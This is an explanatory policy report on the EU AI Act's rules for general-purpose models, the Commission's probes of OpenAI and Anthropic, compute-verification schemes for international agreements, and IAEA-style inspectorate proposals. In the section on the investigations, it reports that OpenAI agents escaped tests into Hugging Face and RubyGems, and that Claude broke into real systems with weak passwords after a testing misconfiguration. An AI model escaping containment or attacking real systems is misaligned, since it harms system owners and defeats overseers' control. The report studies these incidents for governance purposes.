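Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Some models carry *systemic risk*, the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their providers must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The risks include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. All these duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

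The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update this threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. A fixed threshold covers more ordinary models as chips get cheaper, and misses capable models that developers train more efficiently. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but it has to identify them first.

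The biological-weapons rule is therefore already close to being law for models on sale in the EU. The Act requires providers to evaluate such models and leaves the details to the code. Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

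Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, while Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta did not sign. Signing is voluntary, but the law still binds Meta, which must show compliance another way.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market.

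The European Commission has much broader powers of access than the national institutes. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an evaluation may involve the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for any level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't see which tests officials run. When it hires outside experts, it must consider any ties to the industry in their ownership, staff and contracts over at least the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement.

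According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, as recently as May the Commission was waiting for OpenAI to give it the access it had offered to a cybersecurity model, and had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to its Mythos model. A legal right to access is clearly better than depending on the companies' consent. Washington could still press American companies to refuse, as it did with the British institute, but refusing the Commission would now cost them money.

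The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, which seems sensible given the office's size. A panel of 60 independent experts, separate from the UN's Panel, advises the office.

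### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first cases came almost at once and concern the escape of OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude. The break-ins happened after a configuration error at Irregular, a testing partner, gave Claude real internet access when it was supposed to be in a simulation. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that the attacks were fairly simple and relied on things like weak passwords.

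*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission sent information requests in August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarised an October Euronews report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

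On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the answers, and it has fined neither company.

Any case about the incidents, which happened during testing, will have to address Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, says that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

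The Commission has given different answers about whether the rules apply while a model is being tested. It told Soares that the duties on risk cover a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But an official quoted by Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Under the second answer, EU rules would not require a developer to take precautions during testing until containment had already failed, which would be a strange way to regulate containment. It would also be harder to argue, as Bloomberg's sources do, that the companies' fault lay in how they assessed risks during internal research.

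Article 2(8) has its own exception for "testing in real world conditions", according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. This exception does not seem to cover the two companies' agents, even though they were acting on the internet, because the Act defines such testing as something a provider does on purpose to gather data, and neither company meant its agents to attack real systems.

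The whole-life reading works better for a model that the company later sells, because its provider must then show that it managed the risks during development too. An escape during development is therefore evidence about a product on the European market. A model that never leaves the laboratory is harder to cover, but Pistillo argues that the Act can still apply, because letting one's own staff in the EU use a system counts as putting it into service. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, drawing on EU chemicals law, which treats small-scale laboratory science more leniently than product development. On this reading, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to study deception, but not a model that writes code for the company's next product.

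The argument is plausible, but it has gaps, and Pistillo calls the question open. Size is a poor test of what counts as research, because some research is enormous, such as the work at CERN's particle collider. The argument also requires a link to Europe, such as staff there or output used there, and a laboratory could try to avoid one by keeping its strongest model and all of that model's output in California. California's own law, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

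Incident reporting has similar gaps. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reported that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

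### How far one region's law can reach

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) asks whether this will produce a "Brussels effect", in which European rules shape laws or company behaviour elsewhere. Companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to run several versions of a product. The effect could be fairly strong for frontier models, because developers usually train one model and sell it around the world. For example, if Anthropic tests a model on weapons biology for the AI Office, users in Kenya also get a tested model.

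Users outside Europe may get a model before it is tested for the European market, because a developer can launch elsewhere first and come to Europe later, or never. The developer can also give European users stronger safeguards than users elsewhere. If the Commission blocks a dangerous model in Europe, it may remain on sale in other countries.

The Act is even harder to enforce against developers of open models. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that developers based outside the EU face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the Act when they publish open models. That is too strong for a company with European customers, which could be fined or lose those customers, but about right for a small laboratory with no office, sales or assets in the EU. Once people have downloaded the weights, a recall order achieves little. Yet *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply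 to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics may become liable by posting their models online alongside a paper. The Commission could find it easier to enforce the law against a university in Leuven than against an anonymous group overseas.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model on public sale is still covered if an army also buys it, but a model that a defence ministry trains and keeps for itself is not. Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, notes that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, where the Act still applies. Even if that boundary were clear, the Act would not cover purely military models, including those of EU members.

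The EU is also a single party, and its disputes with other governments could affect how it enforces the Act. After the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could bring the same response, and the Commission might then settle for less than its powers allow. European lawmakers can also weaken the Act without asking the countries that have come to rely on it.

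Those countries would also learn little from the Commission's evaluations. Its procedural rules protect business secrets and other confidential information, so officials in Nairobi might read that the Commission had fined a developer without seeing what the Commission's testers found. Without an agreement to share results, they would have to rely on the Commission's conclusions.

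## Checking another country's AI training and computing power

The European Commission can demand access to a frontier model because the developer wants European customers, but no government has such leverage over a laboratory in a rival state. Most researchers who study how two rivals could check on each other start with compute, the computing power used to train and run models. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, explains why. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but frontier training takes thousands of chips, which fill buildings and draw a lot of power. Inspectors can count chips, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

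*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed plan for such checks, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. It proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, so that a state that defeats one still has to defeat the others.

### Correct and complete declarations

Under the plan, organisations that own or use a lot of AI compute would first declare which clusters of chips they have and what they ran on them, including the models, data and code. The threshold would be thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so most universities and small firms would have nothing to declare. A verifier, which could be another government or an international body, would then have two goals.

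One goal is to confirm that the declarations are correct. For the biological-weapons rule, the verifier would check that the model on sale came from the declared training run, and that it underwent the required test before release. A developer can declare a model honestly and still fail the second check if it never tested the model.

The other goal is to establish that the declarations are complete. The verifier has to rule out large undeclared jobs in known data centres, and large data centres that it doesn't know about.

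A state that wants to cheat needs only one gap, so the system is roughly as good as the weakest of these four checks. A perfect system would still only confirm that states follow the rule as written, even if the rule requires only a weak test.

### What each layer observes

The first layer is the records that AI chips produce, which give the most direct view of what a chip does. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. A verifier could use the certificates to spot false declarations and missing jobs.

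The verifier has to trust a chip that the other side owns, operates and may have designed. Manufacturers built these security features mainly for cloud customers, who worry about hackers and other customers. In a dispute between states, the chip designer, the factory, the cloud company and the developer might all be working together against the verifier. Even in easier conditions, researchers with small budgets have broken several of these features, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that current versions for AI chips do not yet cover jobs that run on many chips at once, as all frontier training does.

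The second layer uses separate devices, called network taps, that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. The verifier compares the sample with the traffic that the declared job should produce. Taps are simpler than AI chips, so both sides can inspect them more easily, and engineers can add them to existing equipment. But manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware that connects the chips for taps to cover all the traffic between them. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but cover less of the traffic.

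In the third layer, sensors measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature, without reading any data. If a cluster uses more power than its declared jobs need, or those jobs seem to have run unusually slowly, the chips may also have been doing undeclared work.

Sensors can't identify a model, so Baker and colleagues combine them with re-runs of samples of the declared work. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training. The verifier picks some stretches at random, repeats them on chips it trusts, and checks whether each one ends close to the next snapshot. If 5% of the stretches were false and the check always caught a false one, checking just 60 random stretches would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The check doesn't always catch them yet, because results vary slightly between runs and researchers still need better tests for records constructed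 to pass.

This layer is now being tested in the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary use of models, and work unrelated to AI. The recordings include training hidden within work declared as something else, which is the case that matters to a verifier. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip-usage data. At that accuracy, a verifier would misclassify about 50 of every thousand jobs. The operators were also cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a determined opponent.

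The other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Any of the three could reveal any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues would let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet verifiers regularly in person, so that an employee could report a false declaration without having to seek out a foreign official. Interviewers would keep to a narrow list of agreed questions. Intelligence services need no permission, but they may be unwilling to share their evidence with other countries.

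How well these layers would work is uncertain. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with its Gemini models, so a large secret project would normally have many potential witnesses, but a government could use a smaller, carefully chosen team. Automation also reduces the number of witnesses. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues already describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development. They want the US Congress to legislate protection for whistleblowers, which would help with domestic rules even without a treaty.

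### What could be ready, and when

| Layer | Does it exist today? | Time to build | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from AI chips | Basic versions do, but not ones that rival states could trust | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | About $120 billion to replace 4 million chips |
| Network taps | As designs and research | Under two years for one version, longer for strong security | Possibly millions of devices |
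| Sensors and re-running | As laboratory research | No firm estimate | Sensors for each chip or rack, plus small secure clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes, in other fields | Short | Low |
| Staff interviews | Yes, in other fields | Short | Low |
| National intelligence | Yes | Already operating | Part of existing budgets |

The chip timetable is an estimate that Ansari cites for counters built into the hardware. Baker and colleagues calculated the replacement cost at $30,000 a chip. At that price, replacing all of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips now in the world would cost around $600 billion. No government would pay that for verification alone. But companies replace their chips every few years anyway, so it would be much cheaper to put better security into the next generation and wait for the older chips to be retired.

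The two-year figure for a tap comes from Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. It is for a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips to compare the contents of a chip's memory with the declared job. The device's designers are more cautious. Ansari quotes them as saying that high physical security "could take several years".

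The most useful idea in Scher and Thiergart's paper is that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Suppose a verifier wants to know that 50,000 declared chips are still where they should be. The chips could prove their location, but only if nobody can extract the secret keys inside them. Inspectors could instead start visiting immediately to count the chips and leave security cameras behind. Ansari reaches a similar result in a taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms. Physical inspection is the only one of its six verification methods that Ansari rates as deployable now, and the methods that a treaty would need most are among the least mature.

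Scher and Thiergart also favor limiting how fast small groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, which involves sending little more than text, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the limit without seeing any code. The idea looks less promising now than it did in 2024, because developers have since learned to train models with much less communication between chips. Ansari doubts that built-in limits of this kind will stay useful.

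The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for the hardware that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The estimates probably vary partly because experts define success differently. A chip that no government could ever tamper with may well be impossible. Ansari argues for a lower standard, under which tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find later. A state laboratory might defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing the same to thousands without leaving traces would be far harder. This standard seems sufficient for most purposes, although it would not help much if someone had compromised a whole production line.

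Research on this technology has received very little funding, although treaties might depend on it. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for attachable devices in 2024, and $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in 2025. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed that the US government's testing institute and industry jointly lead a consortium to build and deploy prototypes. If governments signed an agreement next year, they would have to start with declarations, inspectors, cameras and whistleblowers, and add the sensors and taps as those became ready.

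### Finding the chips

Almost all of these methods apply to chips the verifier already knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for agreements or verification systems and concluded that hidden computing capacity is the weakest point. The proposals focus more on what happens inside monitored data centres.

A register of advanced chips would help. Each chip would get an identity at the factory, and its owner would report every sale, move and disposal until the chip was destroyed. Inspectors would check random samples. Very few companies at the start of the supply chain would have to cooperate, since three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The register would become much harder to run if production spread to more companies, for instance because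 China built its own supply chain.

The register would have to include the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are listed as Chinese without a named owner. Many of the rest probably belong to small but legitimate companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips could remain unaccounted for, ten times as many as a very large data centre holds. A verifier who knows who owns a chip may also not know where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the chips, though it was looking just for the largest sites.

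A verifier would need declarations from cloud companies and other businesses as well as from the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the leading developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute. Cloud companies and other businesses hold much of the rest.

Satellites can find big data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program recognised every facility above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but smaller data centres look much like other commercial buildings, and a state might manage to hide a large one. This is why Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret buildings, and why Baker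 and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking for exported advanced chips to help enforce American export controls. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2026 and a version is in the Senate's defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. One tracking method measures how long a chip takes to answer signals from several known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network for sending these signals would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. An international verifier could not use the bill's tracking to locate chips inside the United States or chips that China makes for itself.

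If governments managed to track all new chip production, they would need to search for hidden chips mainly when the agreement began, because the hidden stock could not grow after that. Better training methods would still make those chips more useful every year.

### A worked example

Suppose a country declares a data centre with 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and the chips average 40% of that over 90 days, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

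100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The same period contains 100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million chip-hours. The verifier re-runs samples of the declared jobs and is satisfied that the jobs are genuine. They account for 200 million chip-hours. The other 16 million are 7.4% of the total, or about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations at the same 40% rate.

That is more than twice the amount of training at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. A verifier who has explained almost 93% of the work therefore cannot rule out an undeclared model at the EU's threshold. To rule one out, the verifier would have to explain about 209 million chip-hours, or nearly 97% of the work. If the agreement's limit were 10²⁴ operations, the verifier would have to explain 99.7%.

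The missing hours may have an innocent explanation. Chips break down, wait for repairs or stand idle between jobs, and researchers run many small experiments that nobody records carefully. Power readings would help identify the idle time, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. If the readings showed that 12 million of the 16 million hours were idle, only about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations would be left to explain, which is below the EU's threshold.

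The sensors would have to be accurate, though. A 5% error in measuring the data centre's total work would come to 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Errors also add up across sites. Ten data centres of this size, each with 3% of its work unexplained, would together leave more than 9 × 10²⁵ operations unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors suit only agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared work.

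An unexplained remainder justifies questions but does not prove a violation. The verifier could first request clarification, then investigate the weeks or racks where the gap appeared, then ask for closer monitoring. Baker and colleagues also mention temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Governments would be wise to agree in advance how large a gap justifies each step, because they will probably disagree about how to interpret a 7% gap during a dispute.

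### Checking without learning the secrets

A developer would have to declare its most closely guarded information, including model weights and training code. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model, and the code can be worth almost as much to a competitor. The verifier may also work for a rival government. Baker and colleagues therefore want the declarations to stay inside systems that release only a brief result, such as "compliant" or "not compliant".

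A *trusted cluster* is the simplest arrangement to picture. The verifier supplies the computers and makes sure that nobody has tampered with them. The developer controls the room, watches the operators and checks everything that leaves. The developer loads its model, the verifier runs its tests on it, and a few numbers come out. The UN brief describes a similar idea, a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. Neither side has to trust the other's hardware, but someone has to build the cluster, and the developer has to be willing to move its most valuable file, the model, into it.

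Confidential computing is meant to achieve the same thing inside a chip. Both sides read and approve a program in advance, then supply their data encrypted. The chip runs only that program and signs the result. The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't prepare for them, and the tester never sees the weights. Britain's institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology non-profit. A treaty has to consider attacks by states, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board says the protection probably would not hold against every state.

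A verifier can also keep evidence that it can't read. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, along with the time. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data is altered and can't be used to reconstruct the data. The verifier could later choose a period, and the developer would have to show that its declared jobs produce the same fingerprints, which would prevent it from inventing a history afterwards. The verifier could then confirm what the cluster did, but would still need another test to decide whether that work was allowed.

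This approach would fill a gap in the work of the national institutes. If the fingerprint of the model in the trusted cluster matches that of the model serving the public, the verifier knows, without learning any of the weights, that the laboratory didn't change the model after the test.

Technology can't remove the conflict altogether. Even the size and location of a country's data centres may be sensitive, as the UN brief points out, and detailed power readings could reveal more than the verifier needs. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a precedent from 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year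 left out underground tests.

War on the Rocks applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Each extra check would give more assurance but expose more secrets, while each limit on the checks would leave more doubt for domestic opponents to exploit. Better AI tools would increase both the assurance and the exposure, since a verifier could infer more from the same data. The argument is convincing, and it means governments will have to decide how much doubt to accept. They might accept more in an agreement that only requires warning of large training runs than in one that forbids them, because missing an undeclared run would do less damage than missing a forbidden one. But a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to give any warning.

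### Compute as a measure of danger

This effort would be wasted if the amount of compute were a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Regulators use compute because they can measure it before training begins, when there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it only as a first filter, to identify models that warrant notification and closer testing. Regulators would then choose safety measures based on the test results.

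Even as a filter, a fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to reach a set level of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Efficiency seems to be improving much faster for today's general-purpose models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on a common scale and estimated gains of about sixfold a year.

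At that rate, a model that now takes the example's whole data centre 90 days to train, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, could be matched with about 5 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 9 × 10²⁴ after two, which is below the EU's threshold. After about 17 months, the unexplained 7% of the data centre's work would be enough to train an equally capable model. A remainder that a verifier could reasonably overlook today might therefore be alarming by the middle of 2028.

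Recent models show the same problem. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had usually been too high. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, which would have exempted most of those models from the automatic presumption of systemic risk. Kaplan's statement suggests that outsiders estimate training compute poorly, so a threshold without verified declarations would depend heavily on what companies choose to report.

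Training compute also leaves out some of what makes a model capable. Developers can improve a finished model's performance with relatively little extra training or by letting it work longer on each problem. Ansari notes that most thresholds don't properly count either.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle a great many models or raise their thresholds. Raising the threshold keeps the workload manageable if regulators aim to watch only the few largest projects, but catching every model that could help with biological weapons requires lowering it.

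*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that experts run a broad set of ability tests and lower the compute limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less computation than before. This is more sensible than a fixed limit, but the limit would soon fall to levels that hidden chips could reach quickly. At the rate in the example, 10,000 chips, about the smallest group that satellites reliably find, would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations, but only a month to reach 10²⁵ and three days to reach 10²⁴. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set their strict limits anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, so some could rely on satellites much more than others. With sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall below 10²⁴ in less than three years to keep catching the same abilities.

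Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to monitor the newest models, so that governments understand what is coming and can prepare defences before many others can build similar models. They don't expect it to hold back any ability forever. To support this monitoring, an agreement could use compute to decide who must make declarations and admit inspectors, and capability thresholds to decide which models need extra precautions.

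It may also make sense to count all of a developer's compute instead of one training run at a time. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for the experiments that make training more efficient. A laboratory that trains its best model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations might use many times that amount on research beforehand. A register of chips and their hours of use would include that research, which a threshold for single runs would miss.

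## An inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

Some organisation would have to employ the people who count chips and re-run training jobs. Politicians usually have in mind a new version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. The Pope and the UN Secretary-General were among those who floated the idea in mid-2023, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Alexander Stubb has since said he would prefer such a body, and Støre, who launched the September 2026 Call with him, made the same comparison. The Call does not specify the institution's organs or powers, so the detailed designs come from researchers.

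### How the IAEA works

The IAEA belongs to the UN system but is separate from the Secretariat that Guterres runs. It has its own founding treaty (the Statute), budget and membership. Between yearly conferences, a Board of Governors from 35 countries runs the agency. The outgoing board chooses 13 of these countries, mostly ones with advanced nuclear industries, and the full membership elects the rest. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no country has a veto.

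Inspectors get their rights from a *safeguards agreement* between the agency and a country. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude one that covers all its nuclear material. The country keeps accounts of the material and reports them, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. For each plant they calculate:

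material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,900 kg and has 594 kg left, so 6 kg are missing. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is almost ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month. The 6 kg gap is less than a significant quantity, but inspectors would still ask about it.

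Large plants are harder to check. At one that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and take samples. Most visits follow a schedule based on the type of plant and the amount of material, as Gomes explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The agency can ask for a special inspection when it lacks the information to do its job.

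The Board can declare a country in breach of its agreement and report it to the Security Council. The agency's own penalties are weak. It can withdraw technical help or suspend a member's privileges, but it has to leave sanctions to the Council.

The IAEA's safeguards work receives about €160 million a year in regular contributions, plus voluntary donations. It employs about 280 inspectors, who cover more than 700 nuclear facilities and several hundred smaller sites. By comparison, the European Commission's AI Office has 38 people working on AI safety.

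The agency did not start with these powers:

| Year | Step | What changed for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | The Statute takes effect | They have a legal basis but no detailed rules |
| 1961 | The Board adopts its first safeguards rules | They can check small reactors |
| 1964–68 | The Board extends the rules | They can check large reactors, then plants that reprocess or make fuel |
| 1970 | The NPT takes effect | Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards |
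| 1971 | The Board approves a model agreement | They can check all the nuclear material a country declares |
| 1997 | The Board approves the Additional Protocol | They can look more widely for activities a country has not declared |

Under the Additional Protocol, a country also reports its nuclear research, uranium mining and production of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with a day's notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there, and can wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

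Belfield finds this history somewhat encouraging because it shows that a weak agency can become a strong one. It is less encouraging for AI, because developers would produce many generations of models if an inspectorate had to wait forty years for the right to look for hidden activity.

### What the AI versions would create

One early draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban AI development above an agreed amount of compute and leave the enforcement agency to later negotiations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed such proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and found starting thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. This ten-thousandfold range reflects how little anyone knows about the amount of compute at which AI development becomes dangerous.

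Belfield's International AI Agency would develop in five phases. National institutes would first test the models of 2025, then build up their Network to share data and methods. Governments would use the regular AI summits to agree on common safeguards. Monitoring would begin with simple checks on whether companies had published what they promised, followed by remote checks on chips. Inspectors would try out visits to data centres only in the last phase. The plan has made little progress, since the Network's members still see an unreleased model only when its developer agrees.

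A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that failed the agency's checks, much as the NPT bars exports of nuclear material to countries without safeguards. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield expects the agency to consist of the United States and its allies, because of rivalry with China, Chinese anger at existing chip controls and fears of espionage. This limited membership makes the agency easier to set up, but would leave it without inspectors in China.

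The plan also assumes that frontier training will keep getting bigger, so that a regulator can concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if this stopped being true. Belfield's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, and Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer, which suggests the assumption may not hold.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which development above a compute threshold could continue unless the risk became unacceptable. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine models during training, with access to their inner workings. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, its government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and the United States and China would have to join. An international body might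 carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

Institutes may be able to examine sensitive models only from their own country. In that case, the American institute would decide whether an American company had to stop while its Chinese competitors continued, and other governments would have to accept its verdict. An international inspectorate could check that the examination took place, but it would not make the decision.

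The most drastic design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last for decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they believe nobody yet knows how to build it without risking human extinction. Their agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a level that between 50 and 100 models had passed by mid-2025. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations.

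A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report it in advance, including all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would also check that it used only techniques from an approved list. Countries would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities and register it. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

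| | Belfield's agency | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Halt agreement (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main organs | An international agency that grows out of the Network and the summits | National institutes, perhaps with an international inspectorate | A council of the United States and China, and a technical body under it |
| Trigger | Training above about 10²⁶ operations | Training above a threshold that the institutes set | Approval needed above 10²² operations, ban above 10²⁴ |
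| Inspection rights | Remote monitoring, later visits to the largest data centres | Examination of models during training, routine visits, and visits on suspicion | Access to all declared facilities, and visits on suspicion |
| Response to a breach | No more advanced chips | The government must pause development | Sanctions, and in the end action to disrupt the project |

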